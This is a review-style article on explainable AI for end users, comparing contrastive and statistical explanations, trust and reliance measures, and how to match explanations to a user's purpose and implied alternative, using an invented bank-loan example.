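# Contrastive and statistical explanations for end users, and how to fit them to what the user believes and wants to know

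## Two forms of explanation and what they are meant to change

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Explanations take many forms, but two matter most to someone who has just received an answer and wants to know the reason for it. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by citing what makes the difference between the two. A statistical explanation cites how often an outcome occurs under stated conditions, or how likely some factor makes it. Both forms are much older than AI, and philosophers and psychologists argued over them for decades before computer scientists took them up.

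An invented case shows how the two forms differ. A woman asks her bank for a loan of €10,000. She takes home €2,400 a month, already pays €960 of that (40%) towards other debts, and has never missed a payment. The bank's scoring system refuses the loan, and she asks the bank's AI assistant why. A contrastive answer would be: "The system refused your application rather than approving it because your debt payments take 40% of your income. It would approve the loan if they took 35% or less and the rest of your file stayed the same." A statistical answer would be: "The system refuses 80% of applicants whose debt payments take between 35% and 45% of their income, compared with 30% of all applicants."

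Both answers are true in this case. Applicants who earn more or ask for less have a cutoff other than 35%, so a fifth of the people in her debt bracket still get their loans. From the contrastive answer she learns what to change, or what to dispute if the bank has counted a debt that she has already repaid. After the statistical answer she knows that refusal is usual for people with her level of debt, but still not why she wasn't among the fifth who were approved.

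Lenders have a legal reason to give her some answer. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) cites European data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires "statements of reasons" for refused credit. Neither phrase specifies which form the answer should take.

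### The two forms and their near relatives

In a contrastive explanation, the outcome to be explained is the fact and the alternative is the foil. The terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who also required the explanation to cite a cause that distinguishes the fact from the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a company's decision to hire Person X. X's application is one cause of the hiring, but it doesn't explain why the company hired X rather than rejecting X, because X would have had to apply in either case. Similarly, a college degree that both X and Person Y hold doesn't explain why the company hired X rather than Y.

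In the loan case too, a good answer depends on the foil. The applicant's debts are a good answer if her foil is approval, but not if she is thinking of a colleague with identical debts who got a loan last month, because debts they share can't explain why only the colleague got one. Jacovi and colleagues warn that the foil in the user's mind may differ from the one an explanation assumes, so they recommend stating the foil openly.

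A statistical explanation has a reference class instead of a foil, meaning the group of past cases that supplies the figure. In the loan case, the reference class is past applicants whose debt payments take between 35% and 45% of their income. Philosophers from Carl Hempel to Wesley Salmon have given accounts of this form. In the Explanation Ontology's *Explanation Types*, a catalogue of fifteen kinds of explanation, the typical question for a statistical explanation is what percentage of people with a condition have recovered.

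The counterfactual explanation is the closest relative of the contrastive form. It states what change in the inputs would have changed the output: "If your debt payments were €120 a month lower, the system would have approved the loan." *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which address why a model gave one output instead of another, from counterfactual explanations, which address how to modify the input to make the other output more likely. People often conflate the two, as *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) uses "contrastive" as an umbrella term that includes counterfactuals, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

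The confusion is understandable when there are only two possible outcomes. Any change that gets the applicant out of "refused" puts her in "approved", which is her foil, so what made the difference and what she would have to change are usually the same thing. In the formal treatment in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), the two kinds of explanation coincide when the explanation cites a single factor. But if the bank can also offer a smaller loan, a change that ends the refusal might bring her €6,000 instead of the €10,000 she wanted, so an answer has to specify which alternative it addresses. Even with two outcomes, a counterfactual can cite something other than the reason for the refusal. "If you had asked for €5,000, the system would have approved" may be true, but the amount does not distinguish her from the people who asked for €10,000 and got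 it.

Two other styles are easy to mistake for the main forms. One, which Binns and colleagues call input influence, lists each input with the strength and direction of its effect: debt share, strongly against; payment record, in favour; years in the job, slightly in favour. It resembles a contrastive explanation but leaves the reader to guess the foil, and which inputs are relevant depends on the foil. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a short biography that a classifier labels "dentist". A link to a medical centre separates a dentist from an accountant, but hardly from a surgeon.

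A case-based explanation presents a similar past case, such as an earlier applicant with the same income and debts whom the system also refused. Like a statistical explanation, it uses other people's cases, but a single case doesn't show how often an outcome occurs. Binns and colleagues also describe a "demographic" style, which gives outcome figures for groups such as an age band. This is a statistical explanation whose reference class is a demographic group.

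### Miller's two claims

Much of the current interest in contrastive explanations, and much of the suspicion of statistical ones, goes back to one survey. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; usually cited by its journal date of 2019) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Tim Miller complained that AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He listed four major findings that he thought most of them did not know, two of which bear on the choice between contrastive and statistical explanations.

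Miller argues that "explanations are contrastive", meaning that people ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Q is the foil, the outcome that did not happen. Miller connects this with evidence that people ask for explanations mostly when something surprises them. If the applicant expected approval, approval is her foil. Miller calls foils "counterfactual cases", which adds to the confusion over terms, but he carefully distinguishes them from the counterfactuals in theories of causation, which imagine that the cause did not happen.

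The claim is contested. Miller reports an objection from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who hold that some why-questions concern a plain fact and have no hidden foil. They say people ask these questions out of curiosity, and a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that Miller wrote with colleagues, puts the finding more cautiously: "more accurately, why-questions are contrastive". This describes what people ask, and it does not follow that an answer without a foil fails or that an answer with one helps. On AI, Miller writes only that "one can argue" that laypeople will find contrastive explanations more intuitive and more valuable, a prediction drawn from how people explain things to one another.

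Miller heads his finding about statistics "Probabilities probably don't matter", but the text beneath makes a weaker claim. He grants that truth and likelihood are important and that probabilities "really do matter", and argues that citing them works less well than citing causes. A statistical generalisation, he writes, is "unsatisfying, unless accompanied by an underlying causal explanation for the generalisation itself". People often leave out this condition when they repeat the claim, but it means that an explanation can use statistics if it also gives the cause behind them.

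Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. She will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class also scored about 50%. A reason why most of the class scored that is better, and a reason for her own mark is better still. Citing the 80% refusal rate in the loan case is like citing the class's marks. The explanation improves once the assistant adds the reason for the refusals: people who already pay out that much have little left when an unexpected bill arrives, and 18% of them fall behind on a new loan, against 6% of other borrowers.

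Whether an explanation is good depends on the question, as an example that Miller takes from Josephson and Josephson shows. Someone draws a red ball from a bag that holds only red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer to "why is this ball red?", where the right answer is that somebody painted it, but a good answer to "why did a red ball come out?". Likewise, a branch manager who asks why refusals rose in March may be satisfied to learn that more of that month's applicants had heavy debts.

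The evidence for this second claim is weaker than its fame suggests. The exam and the bag of balls are arguments, and most of the experiments Miller reports alongside them test a different question, whether people prefer the explanation that is most likely to be true. In one, Tania Lombrozo described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Participants tended to prefer the single disease even when the combination was more probable. This preference weakened when she gave them the base rates, and weakened further when she gave them the joint probability, so numbers did influence people, especially when the arithmetic was done for them. Prasada and Dillingham's work is more relevant to the claim. Their participants rated explanations that cited a feature belonging to a kind of thing (a bee's stinger) well above explanations that cited a mere regularity (the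 paint mark that keepers put on queen bees).

These participants were not deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer, so the evidence does not cover that decision. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but a user may instead wonder "how often is this system right about people like me?" A percentage may be exactly what that user needs.

### Belief, trust and reliance

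An explanation can change the user's belief and trust as well as her satisfaction, which is often the least important of the three. Belief is how far the user thinks this particular answer is true. In the loan case, the applicant might come to accept that the loan would have overstretched her. Trust is her willingness to depend on the system, and it can show in what she says or does.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, urge researchers to distinguish what people say about their trust in a system from how they act. Following John Lee and Katrina See, they define trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Stated trust is what people report of this attitude on a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour that follows from the system's advice.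 An applicant who drops the matter and starts paying down her debts is relying on the system's answer, however much trust she would report, while one who demands a human review is not.

Confusing trust with reliance has made research results hard to compare. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that both reported on "trust". Lai and Tan measured it as the share of cases in which people went along with the machine, and found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale, and found that their explanations improved comprehension but did not change trust. The results seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. In another experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

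More reliance is not automatically better. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put a number on one way of missing it. Their measure, false trust, is the share of the answers a user accepts that are in fact wrong:

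False trust = wrong answers the user accepts ÷ all answers the user accepts

An invented example shows why this figure should not be read alone. A system gives 100 answers, 50 of them right. A user judges each answer first without an explanation and then with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 20 | 30 |
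| Acceptance | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy of judgement | 60% | 60% |
| False trust | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 30 ÷ 70 = 43% |

Accuracy of judgement is the number of right answers the user accepts plus the number of wrong answers the user rejects. Without the explanation, this is 30 + 30 = 60, and with it, 40 + 20 = 60. The explanation makes the user agree more often but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a designer who looked only at acceptance would mistake it for a success.

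False trust can mislead too. Palod and colleagues point out that a user who calls every answer wrong gets the best score. Strictly, that user has no score, because the formula divides by zero. But a user who accepts one right answer and rejects the other 99 scores a perfect 0% while judging only 51 of the 100 correctly (the accepted answer and the 50 wrong ones). Readers therefore have to consider acceptance, accuracy and false trust together.

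The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on how often the system is right. In the example, the user accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones with an explanation, and 60% and 40% without it. If the system is right 90% of the time and the user keeps the same habits, the explanation raises the accuracy of the user's judgements from 60% to 76%, simply because the user agrees more often with a system that is usually right. False trust rises only from about 7% to 8%. An explanation that only persuades would therefore seem to help. Palod and colleagues guard against this in their experiment by showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones.

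### Two ways of measuring the effect

The easiest way to find out what an explanation does is to ask people, as Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) did in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online. Participants looked at charts from technical XAI tools in seven scenarios, including credit risk. They saw every chart twice, once alone and once next to a plain-language explanation that a large language model had written from the image and some background on the task. After each viewing, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trust in its prediction.

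The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, from starting averages of 3.61 and 3.76. The researchers preregistered the study. Each participant served as their own comparison, so differences between people cannot account for the result. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the gains among those 75 were slightly larger. An earlier sample of 63, using explanations from an older model, showed a similar pattern. The study is solid evidence that people feel better informed and more confident with such a text beside the chart.

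The study by Truss and colleagues cannot show that the gain in trust was justified, because it did not test whether participants had read the charts correctly or would have acted on the predictions. Almost all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that this is equally consistent with participants understanding more and with a logical-sounding text giving them an illusion of understanding. The trust question asked about the model's prediction, so it measured something closer to belief than to trust in the system. It was also the only question on trust, and according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments in this field, single questions are usually less reliable than longer scales. The survey also found several studies in which questionnaire answers and behaviour disagreed.

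Two details of the study are reasons for more caution. About 59% of participants said they used XAI tools at least weekly, so they are not typical of the general public. In the circuit-board scenario, participants also read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That scenario was one of the two with the strongest gains on both questions, and some of its gain in trust may be a response to the reported accuracy.

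Researchers can instead observe what people do after they see the advice. When the task calls for a number, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the system's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who puts a risk at 10%, sees the system's figure of 30% and settles on 20% has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. When the task is a choice between two options, researchers can count how often people change their minds.

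Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, did the latter. Their 283 participants each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a choice, saw the AI system's suggestion, and chose again. The system was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion; the others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced it, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

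When the system disagreed with their first choice, participants switched 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases in which the system was right and 34% of those in which it was wrong. These rates, which a questionnaire could not supply, show that participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but also that they rejected about half of the corrections they needed and gave up a right answer about a third of the time when the system was wrong. Even so, their accuracy rose from 65.5% on first choices to 72.3% on final ones.

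Text explanations had the largest effect on switching. Spillner and colleagues describe participants who saw them as 6.5 times as likely to switch as those who saw no explanation, but this overstates the effect because 6.5 is an odds ratio. It would raise a 33% chance of switching (odds of 1 to 2) to 76% (odds of 3.25 to 1), a little more than double. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22, and it applies to participants with no prior experience of AI. Among those participants, the ones who saw a text explanation switched almost as often when the system was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%).

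Counting changes of mind gives no information when the user and the system agree from the start, even if both are wrong. Making people commit to a first choice may also affect their later decision, since participants who had spent longer on that choice were less willing to give it up. In this study, the comparison between text explanations and no explanation also spans two rounds of data collection with different advice systems. The whole analysis is exploratory because Spillner and colleagues abandoned their original questions when they saw the data.

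An attention check changed their plans. In the second round, they hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to pick the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The system had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the system's suggestion when it matched their own view. A change of mind shows that the advice and whatever accompanied it influenced someone, but not that they read the explanation.

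## Reading the user's purpose from the question

People ask AI systems why they gave an answer, what would happen if something changed, how to get a different result, and how sure the system is. Researchers have catalogued such questions so that designers can look up a suitable form of explanation for each. But these catalogues match explanations to the question alone, and people who ask the same question in the same words may want the answer for different purposes.

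### Matching the form to the question

Several catalogues of users' questions derive from the work of Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who studied programs that act on information about their surroundings, such as an app that recognises whether its user is sitting, standing or walking. They collected people's questions about scenarios involving such programs. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists the resulting types. Four concern the state of the system (its inputs, its output, the other outputs it could give, and its certainty), and four concern its reasoning (why, why not, what if and how to). In Lim and Dey's early experiments, answers to "why" and "why not" improved understanding and trust the most. In later studies, though, people with the same aim asked different questions. To learn how a phone app would behave in a new situation, some asked "what if", while others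 acted out the situation and then asked "why".

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) adapted these types to machine learning. They started with existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each could answer. This added two types: how to get a different result, and what could change without affecting the result. Their "question bank" has nine categories: why, why not, what if, the two new types, how the system works overall, its training data, its output and its performance. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, who together mentioned 170 questions that users ask. The bank covered 124 of these. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, and the remaining 24 led to new entries, such as questions about how the system changes over time.

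The later guide *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) pairs each category with a form of answer. The table below applies the relevant pairings to the loan case and adds a last row for "how often".

| Question | Form of answer | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Why was I refused? | The features that did most to determine the result | "Your debt payments take 40% of your income." |
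| Why wasn't I approved? | Contrastive: what separates this result from the alternative | "Your debt payments take 40% of your income, and approval would require 35% or less." |
| How can I get approved? | Counterfactual: a change that would produce the other result | "Cut your debt payments from €960 a month to €840." |
| What could change without affecting the result? | The range within which the result stays the same | "Any debt payments above €840 a month would lead to a refusal if the rest of your file stayed the same." |
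| What if I paid €60 a month less? | The result of the change that the user names | "The system would still refuse, because your payments would take 37.5% of your income." |
| How sure are you? | The system's accuracy, or its uncertainty about this case | "Of borrowers with this much debt, 18% fall behind on a new loan." |
| How often does this happen? | Statistical: the frequency in a reference class | "The system refuses 80% of applicants in your debt bracket, and 30% of all applicants." |

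The practitioners found that tools that answered "why" often failed on "why not", although the first two rows look almost the same. One practitioner worked on a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. A standard explanation method would give the boot cut as the reason an item was unlikely to sell, without showing the user whether a skinny cut would have done better. Lim and Dey's scheme has a similar gap. Lim and colleagues point out that a "why not" answer also shows the user what to change if it is given as a rule ("35% or less"), but not if it is given as weights ("debt share, strongly against").

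None of the nine categories covers how often an outcome occurs among people like the user. The nearest, performance, covers how often the system is right. Lim and colleagues come closer by distinguishing three kinds of certainty: how likely the outcome is in general, how confident the system is in this case, and how likely the outcome is given only some features of the case, such as the risk of a disease for all men. The last is a statistical explanation, with men as the reference class.

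The practitioners repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, especially for users with no background in AI. This is weak evidence that end users don't want numbers, because Liao and colleagues asked designers at a single company, not users, and the designers mostly complained that accuracy figures and confidence scores give people nothing to act on. A figure for people like the user may be easier to act on, but Liao and colleagues did not test that.

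### The Explanation Ontology

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, built one so that designers could look up which type of explanation suits a question and what a system needs to produce it. They also planned software that would choose the explanation type automatically, as MetaExplainer now does.

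The Explanation Ontology started with nine explanation types from the research literature. Four are the contrastive, counterfactual, case-based and statistical types. The other five are contextual (what about the wider situation prompted this?), everyday (why does this make sense, in terms I already know?), scientific (which studies support it?), simulation-based (what would happen if I followed the advice?) and trace-based (what steps did the system take?). The online version has since added six more from work by Zhou and colleagues, several of which suit people who are subject to a decision. The six cover the data, the rationale, fairness, the impact on the person, safety and performance, and responsibility, which includes whom to contact for a human review.

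Each entry has a definition, a typical question and conditions that a system must meet. These are the two entries that matter most here:

| | Contrastive | Statistical |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An answer to "why this output instead of that output", which compares the output and the facts that led to it with another output and the facts that would have led there | An account of an outcome that draws on data about how often events occur under stated conditions, or on numerical evidence of how likely a factor is to influence the result |
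| Typical question | "Why drug A over drug B the one I am typically prescribed?" | "What percentage of people with this condition have recovered?" |
| Conditions | The system recommended A, and the facts behind A are known. Another recommendation, B, was possible or did occur, and the facts behind B are known. A and B are comparable. | There is numerical evidence or an estimate of likelihood for the recommendation, from data on how often the outcome it describes occurs. |

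The catalogue uses "foil" for the facts behind B, whereas Lipton uses it for B itself. The patient's question, the typical contrastive example, is unusually helpful because the patient names the alternative and mentions that it is the usual prescription. A loan applicant who asks "why was I refused?" does neither, so someone has to work out her foil before the catalogue entry is useful.

A designer can use the conditions to check whether the system can produce an explanation, but not whether the user needs it. A bank that keeps records of its decisions could meet the condition for statistical explanations with every refusal. The entry for statistical explanations also doesn't require a figure for comparison, so "the system refuses 80% of applicants like you" would qualify even if the system refused 80% of everyone. On the catalogue's web page, five of the six added types have the same formal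 definition as everyday explanations, and the sixth has the same one as counterfactual explanations. A program that relied on those definitions could not distinguish between types that share one.

To find out which types of explanation people want, Chari and colleagues held a panel with three diabetes specialists, built a prototype that advised on treatment, and watched clinicians use it on a complex patient. Clinicians needed everyday and contextual explanations more than half the time. They drew heavily on "clinical pearls", rules of thumb from their own experience, and on the particulars of the patient. They wanted contrastive explanations when they were weighing one option against another. In the worked example, a clinician asks "Why Drug B over Drug A?" The answer is that drug A is not enough for this patient, who has high blood sugar, and that the guidelines prefer drug B. The clinician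 would not learn what was wrong with drug A from the second reason alone.

The paper gives examples of when clinicians would need contrastive, counterfactual, scientific and trace-based explanations, but none for statistical ones. Statistical explanations come up only in a sample question for designers about which type of explanation can supply numbers on patients taking a drug. Three specialists in one field are too few to show that people rarely want statistics, and doctors may already know the figures a patient would ask for.

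### One question, four purposes

A question's wording rarely reveals why the person is asking. Liao and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users ask why a delivery will be late so they can decide what to do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call may solve a small problem. Even with an accurate list of the features that influenced the prediction, they might still not know whether a call could help.

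The loan applicant's "why was I refused?" could have at least four purposes, and each calls for a different answer.

| She asks in order to | A good answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contest the decision | The reasons the system actually used, the data behind them, and someone who can review the case | "Your debt payments come to €960 a month, which is 40% of your income. Here are the debts we counted. If we have overstated them by €120 a month or more, contact the lending team and an employee will review the decision." |
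| Reapply | A change that she can make, its size, and what has to stay the same | "Bring your debt payments down to €840 a month or less. If the rest of your file stays the same, the system will approve the €10,000." |
| Understand | The cause behind the rule, with figures that support it | "People who already pay out this much have little left when an unexpected bill arrives. 18% of them fall behind on a new loan, against 6% of other borrowers." |
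| Decide whether to believe the system | How often its concern proves justified for similar people, and what it cannot know | "Of borrowers with debts like yours, 18% fall behind and 82% do not. The system sees only the figures in your file, so it cannot tell which group you would be in." |

Some of the numbers appear twice, for different purposes. The €120 is the error she would have to prove if she contests the decision, and the cut she would have to make if she reapplies. Comparing the 18% with the 6% explains the bank's caution, while presenting it with the 82% shows her that the bank is turning away many people who would have repaid.

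Lim and colleagues arrive at a similar division from theory. They match "inputs", "why" and "why not" with the goal of narrowing down causes, certainty and similar cases with learning how the system behaves in general, and "how to" and "what if" with predicting and controlling it. They say they know of no explanation based on feature weights that serves prediction and control, although such explanations are among the most common. They propose these matches in a position paper and did not test them on users.

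Purpose also affects how faithful an explanation has to be. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that a plausible account may be enough for a user who is only surprised, as long as it is consistent with what the system does. For compliance and accountability, people need reasons that come from the decision process itself. Many explanation tools only approximate that process from the outside, and the user may have no way to tell. If the account is slightly wrong, an applicant who wants to understand lending may lose little, but one who is contesting a refusal could spend weeks disputing a debt that didn't affect the decision.

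The most direct way to find out a user's purpose is to ask. In the 2021 guide, Liao and colleagues tell designers to collect users' questions, then ask them why they want to know and what they would count as a good answer. The team tried this with nine doctors and research nurses who were helping to design a system that predicts unplanned hospital stays. The nine participants produced 54 questions and 37 passages about why they asked and what they expected from the answers.

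### Evidence that purpose changes preference

Two research groups have tested whether the kind of explanation people prefer depends on their situation and goals. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in a smart home or office, where devices follow automatic rules. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. In one scene, the lights are at 70% brightness. The causal explanation is that only one person is in the room, and the counterfactual explanation is that the lights would be at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector.

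People did not prefer either causal or counterfactual explanations overall. Causal explanations came first slightly more often, but also last more often. People favoured causal explanations under time pressure, but strongly preferred counterfactuals when they felt a great need for an explanation and wanted to change the situation. At the end, participants rated the language of the causal explanations well above that of the counterfactuals (4.24 against 2.94), but rated the content of the counterfactuals marginally higher (3.65 against 3.53). Clumsy wording may therefore explain some of the counterfactuals' disadvantage.

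The finding about purpose is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Trapp and colleagues recruited their 17 participants through personal contacts, and the paper reports no statistical tests for the differences between situations. Part of the result is close to circular, because people who initially said they preferred solutions to reasons later chose the explanations that offered solutions. It is also debatable which explanations offered a solution. The paper gives a locked meeting room as an example of a counterfactual that people could act on, but the explanation was that the door would be open "if it was not before 8:30 a.m."

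*Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger experiments. In the first, which concerned expectations, 83 participants played the director of a childcare centre or a sales representative at a phone company. They guessed what would happen to an applicant or a customer, saw the system's prediction, and compared two explanations of it. The basic explanation stated the rule that the system had applied. The contrastive one included the same rule but contrasted it with what someone might have expected from the data, using statistics to establish that expectation. For example, children who already have good childcare are more likely to go on the waiting list than to get priority (54% against 11%), but such children are almost certain to get priority if they are of average health and their parents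 have demanding jobs.

When participants preferred one explanation over the other, they chose the contrastive version 71% of the time in the childcare task and 60% of the time in the phone task. It was most valuable when the system's prediction differed from the participant's own guess, and in the phone task people preferred it only in those cases. In the childcare task, participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the system's reasoning on a five-point scale. The contrastive version scored 3.61 whether or not the prediction matched their guess, but the basic version scored 3.20 when it matched and 2.66 when it didn't, so the contrastive version's advantage grew from 0.41 to 0.95 points. When the childcare prediction matched their guess, participants also thought the contrastive version contained more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material than the basic one.

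The contrastive explanations averaged 60 words, compared with 29 for the others, and Maruf and colleagues could not separate the effect of length from that of contrast. Length is unlikely to explain all of the contrastive explanations' popularity, because one kind was no more popular than the shorter alternative. This kind addressed a factor's surprising lack of influence on an expected outcome.

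The second experiment tested purpose directly. Its 89 participants took the part of three patients whose risk of heart disease the system had rated high or low. For each patient they received a goal: to understand the system's reasoning, to change a high-risk prediction or to keep a low-risk one. After a basic explanation, they picked at least three of six follow-up questions and rated the answers. These were the three highest-ranked questions for each goal:

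| Goal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the reasoning | How to get the other result | Which factors the system ignores | Why not the other result |
| Change the result | How to get the other result | What if one factor changed | Which factors the system uses |
| Keep the result | What could change without affecting the result | How to get the other result | Which factors the system uses |

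Users' goals clearly mattered for some questions. "What could change without affecting the result" came first for people who wanted to keep their result and last for everyone else. Goals also affected the ratings, but mainly for people who wanted to change the result. They rated the answer to "how to get the other result" 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness, against 5.12 for the basic explanation. For the other two goals, usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between the types of answer.

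Maruf and colleagues conclude that the choices differ enough between goals to justify tailoring explanations. They base this on overlap scores of 0.34 to 0.40 between pairs of goals, where 0 means no questions in common and 1 means the same questions in the same order. But someone who picked three of the six questions at random each time would score about 0.33 on a simple version of the measure, so much of the variation could be chance. Each goal also belonged to a single patient, so some differences may reflect the patient's details rather than the goal.

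"How to get the other result" was popular in the heart-disease experiment, which offered it to participants as an option, but the designers at IBM had recalled only three questions from users about counterfactual cases of any kind. Liao and colleagues suggest that such questions were rare because few commercial products offered these explanations, and people may start to want a type of explanation once they know it exists. A catalogue that draws only on what users ask unprompted will therefore miss some of what they would find useful.

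### Two hard cases

Suppose the applicant asks "how sure are you?" when she really wants reasons. In the catalogues, this is a question about certainty, which calls for a number. Even people who want a number can find it hard to interpret. A practitioner in the IBM interviews reported that users who see a confidence score struggle to tell whether it means that the system will do what they want or that they can trust it. In the loan case, the bank can be certain that its system applied the 35% limit while estimating only an 18% risk that she would fall behind. If the assistant replies "99% sure", she may conclude that the bank thinks she is almost certain to default.

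A safer reply answers the literal question briefly and adds the main reason: "We are not predicting that you would fall behind, since 82% of borrowers with debts like yours don't. We refused because your debt payments take 40% of your income, and the limit for this loan is 35%." This adds an unneeded sentence if she wanted only the number, but her next question will probably show which part she cared about. Conversely, Lim and colleagues observe that someone who asks "why" may simply want to see the inputs, and then a list of the debts that the bank counted would be enough.

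Users with two purposes are harder to serve, and may be common. One clinician in the hospital project asked 12 questions about the same system. She wanted to know why a patient was at risk so that she could do something about it, what had worked for similar patients so that she could check her own plan, and what data the system had learned from so that she could decide when to trust her own experience over its advice. A question's category in a catalogue can also leave out part of what the user needs. Liao and colleagues classify her question about similar patients who had done well as "how to get a different result", which calls for a counterfactual. But she explained that she wanted to know "what would specifically work for patients like mine", which also requires knowing how often each treatment had succeeded.

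When a user has two purposes that call for different answers, the order of the answers matters. Suppose the loan applicant suspects a mistake but would also like to reapply. If the assistant starts with "cut your payments by €120 a month", she may spend money on a problem that exists only in the bank's records. The assistant should first show her the debts that the bank counted. If €50 a month belongs to a loan she has already repaid, her true payments are €910, or 38% of her income. The system would still refuse her, but she would have to cut €70 a month instead of €120.

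## Finding the alternative the user has in mind

An assistant that understands the applicant's purpose can still answer the wrong question. "Why was I refused?" leaves out the foil, the alternative she has in mind, and she may learn nothing from a true answer that assumes the wrong one. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and reportedly answered "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The money would have been in the banks whether or not he robbed them, so it can't have made him a robber.

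The loan applicant could have any of at least three foils in mind. If she is comparing the refusal with an approval, the familiar answer about the 35% limit works.

She may instead be thinking of last year, when the bank lent her €10,000 on the same income. Then she needs to know what has changed since. Her debt payments took 30% of her income before that loan, and repaying it added €240 a month, which brought them to 40%.

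Or she may be thinking of her colleague, who has the same pay and debts and got a loan last month. If the assistant then cites the 40%, she may conclude that the bank treats the two of them differently. The difference is that the colleague asked for €5,000, so the amount is the right answer here, though it is a poor one when the foil is approval. The bank can't disclose the colleague's file, so the assistant would have to explain this using her own: "With your income and debts, the system would approve €5,000 but not €10,000."

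### Types of contrast

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber have names for the contrasts in these three cases. A P-contrast compares two properties of the same thing (refused rather than approved), a T-contrast compares the same thing at two times (refused now, approved last year), and an O-contrast compares two things (the applicant and her colleague).

The psychologist Denis Hilton divides contrasts differently. In *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991), he argues that several theories of how people identify causes share the same logic but apply to questions with different foils. His example is why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the foil is beating Japan by conventional means, people cite the deaths an invasion would have caused. If the foil is dropping a bomb on North Korea in 1951, they might say that in 1945 the US had no nuclear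 retaliation to fear. Saying that the US was at war with Japan does not answer the first question, because that would have been true either way.

The table applies the contrasts that Hilton lists to the loan.

| The event rather than | The applicant's question | What a good answer addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Its not happening | "Why did the system refuse me?" | The condition that led to the refusal: debt payments above 35% of her income |
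| The normal case | "Why me, when most people get their loans?" | What is unusual about her file |
| Another choice | "Why refuse me instead of offering me less?" | Why the system considered only the €10,000 she asked for |
| What should have happened | "Why refuse someone who has never missed a payment?" | Why a clean record does not outweigh heavy debts |
| The intended result | "I paid off my credit card first. Why didn't that work?" | How far her effort fell short: another €120 a month |

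The applicant who asks about missed payments already has a view about what the bank ought to do, and she will probably reject an answer that only restates the rule. Her question is the easiest to mishandle because it looks like a request for a cause.

Lists like these help a designer think of possible foils, but as Besch and Gerstenberg point out, they do not show how a listener works out which foil a questioner means. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that the relevant alternatives often depend on the context, including the questioner's interests, which is true but too general to build into an assistant.

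### How people infer the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg tested three more specific ideas. A listener might choose the alternative that seemed most likely beforehand, the one most similar to what happened, or the one that seems most likely to have happened instead, now that the outcome is known. They recruited 200 people in the United States online. Everyone read the same 15 vignettes, three versions of each of five everyday scenes.

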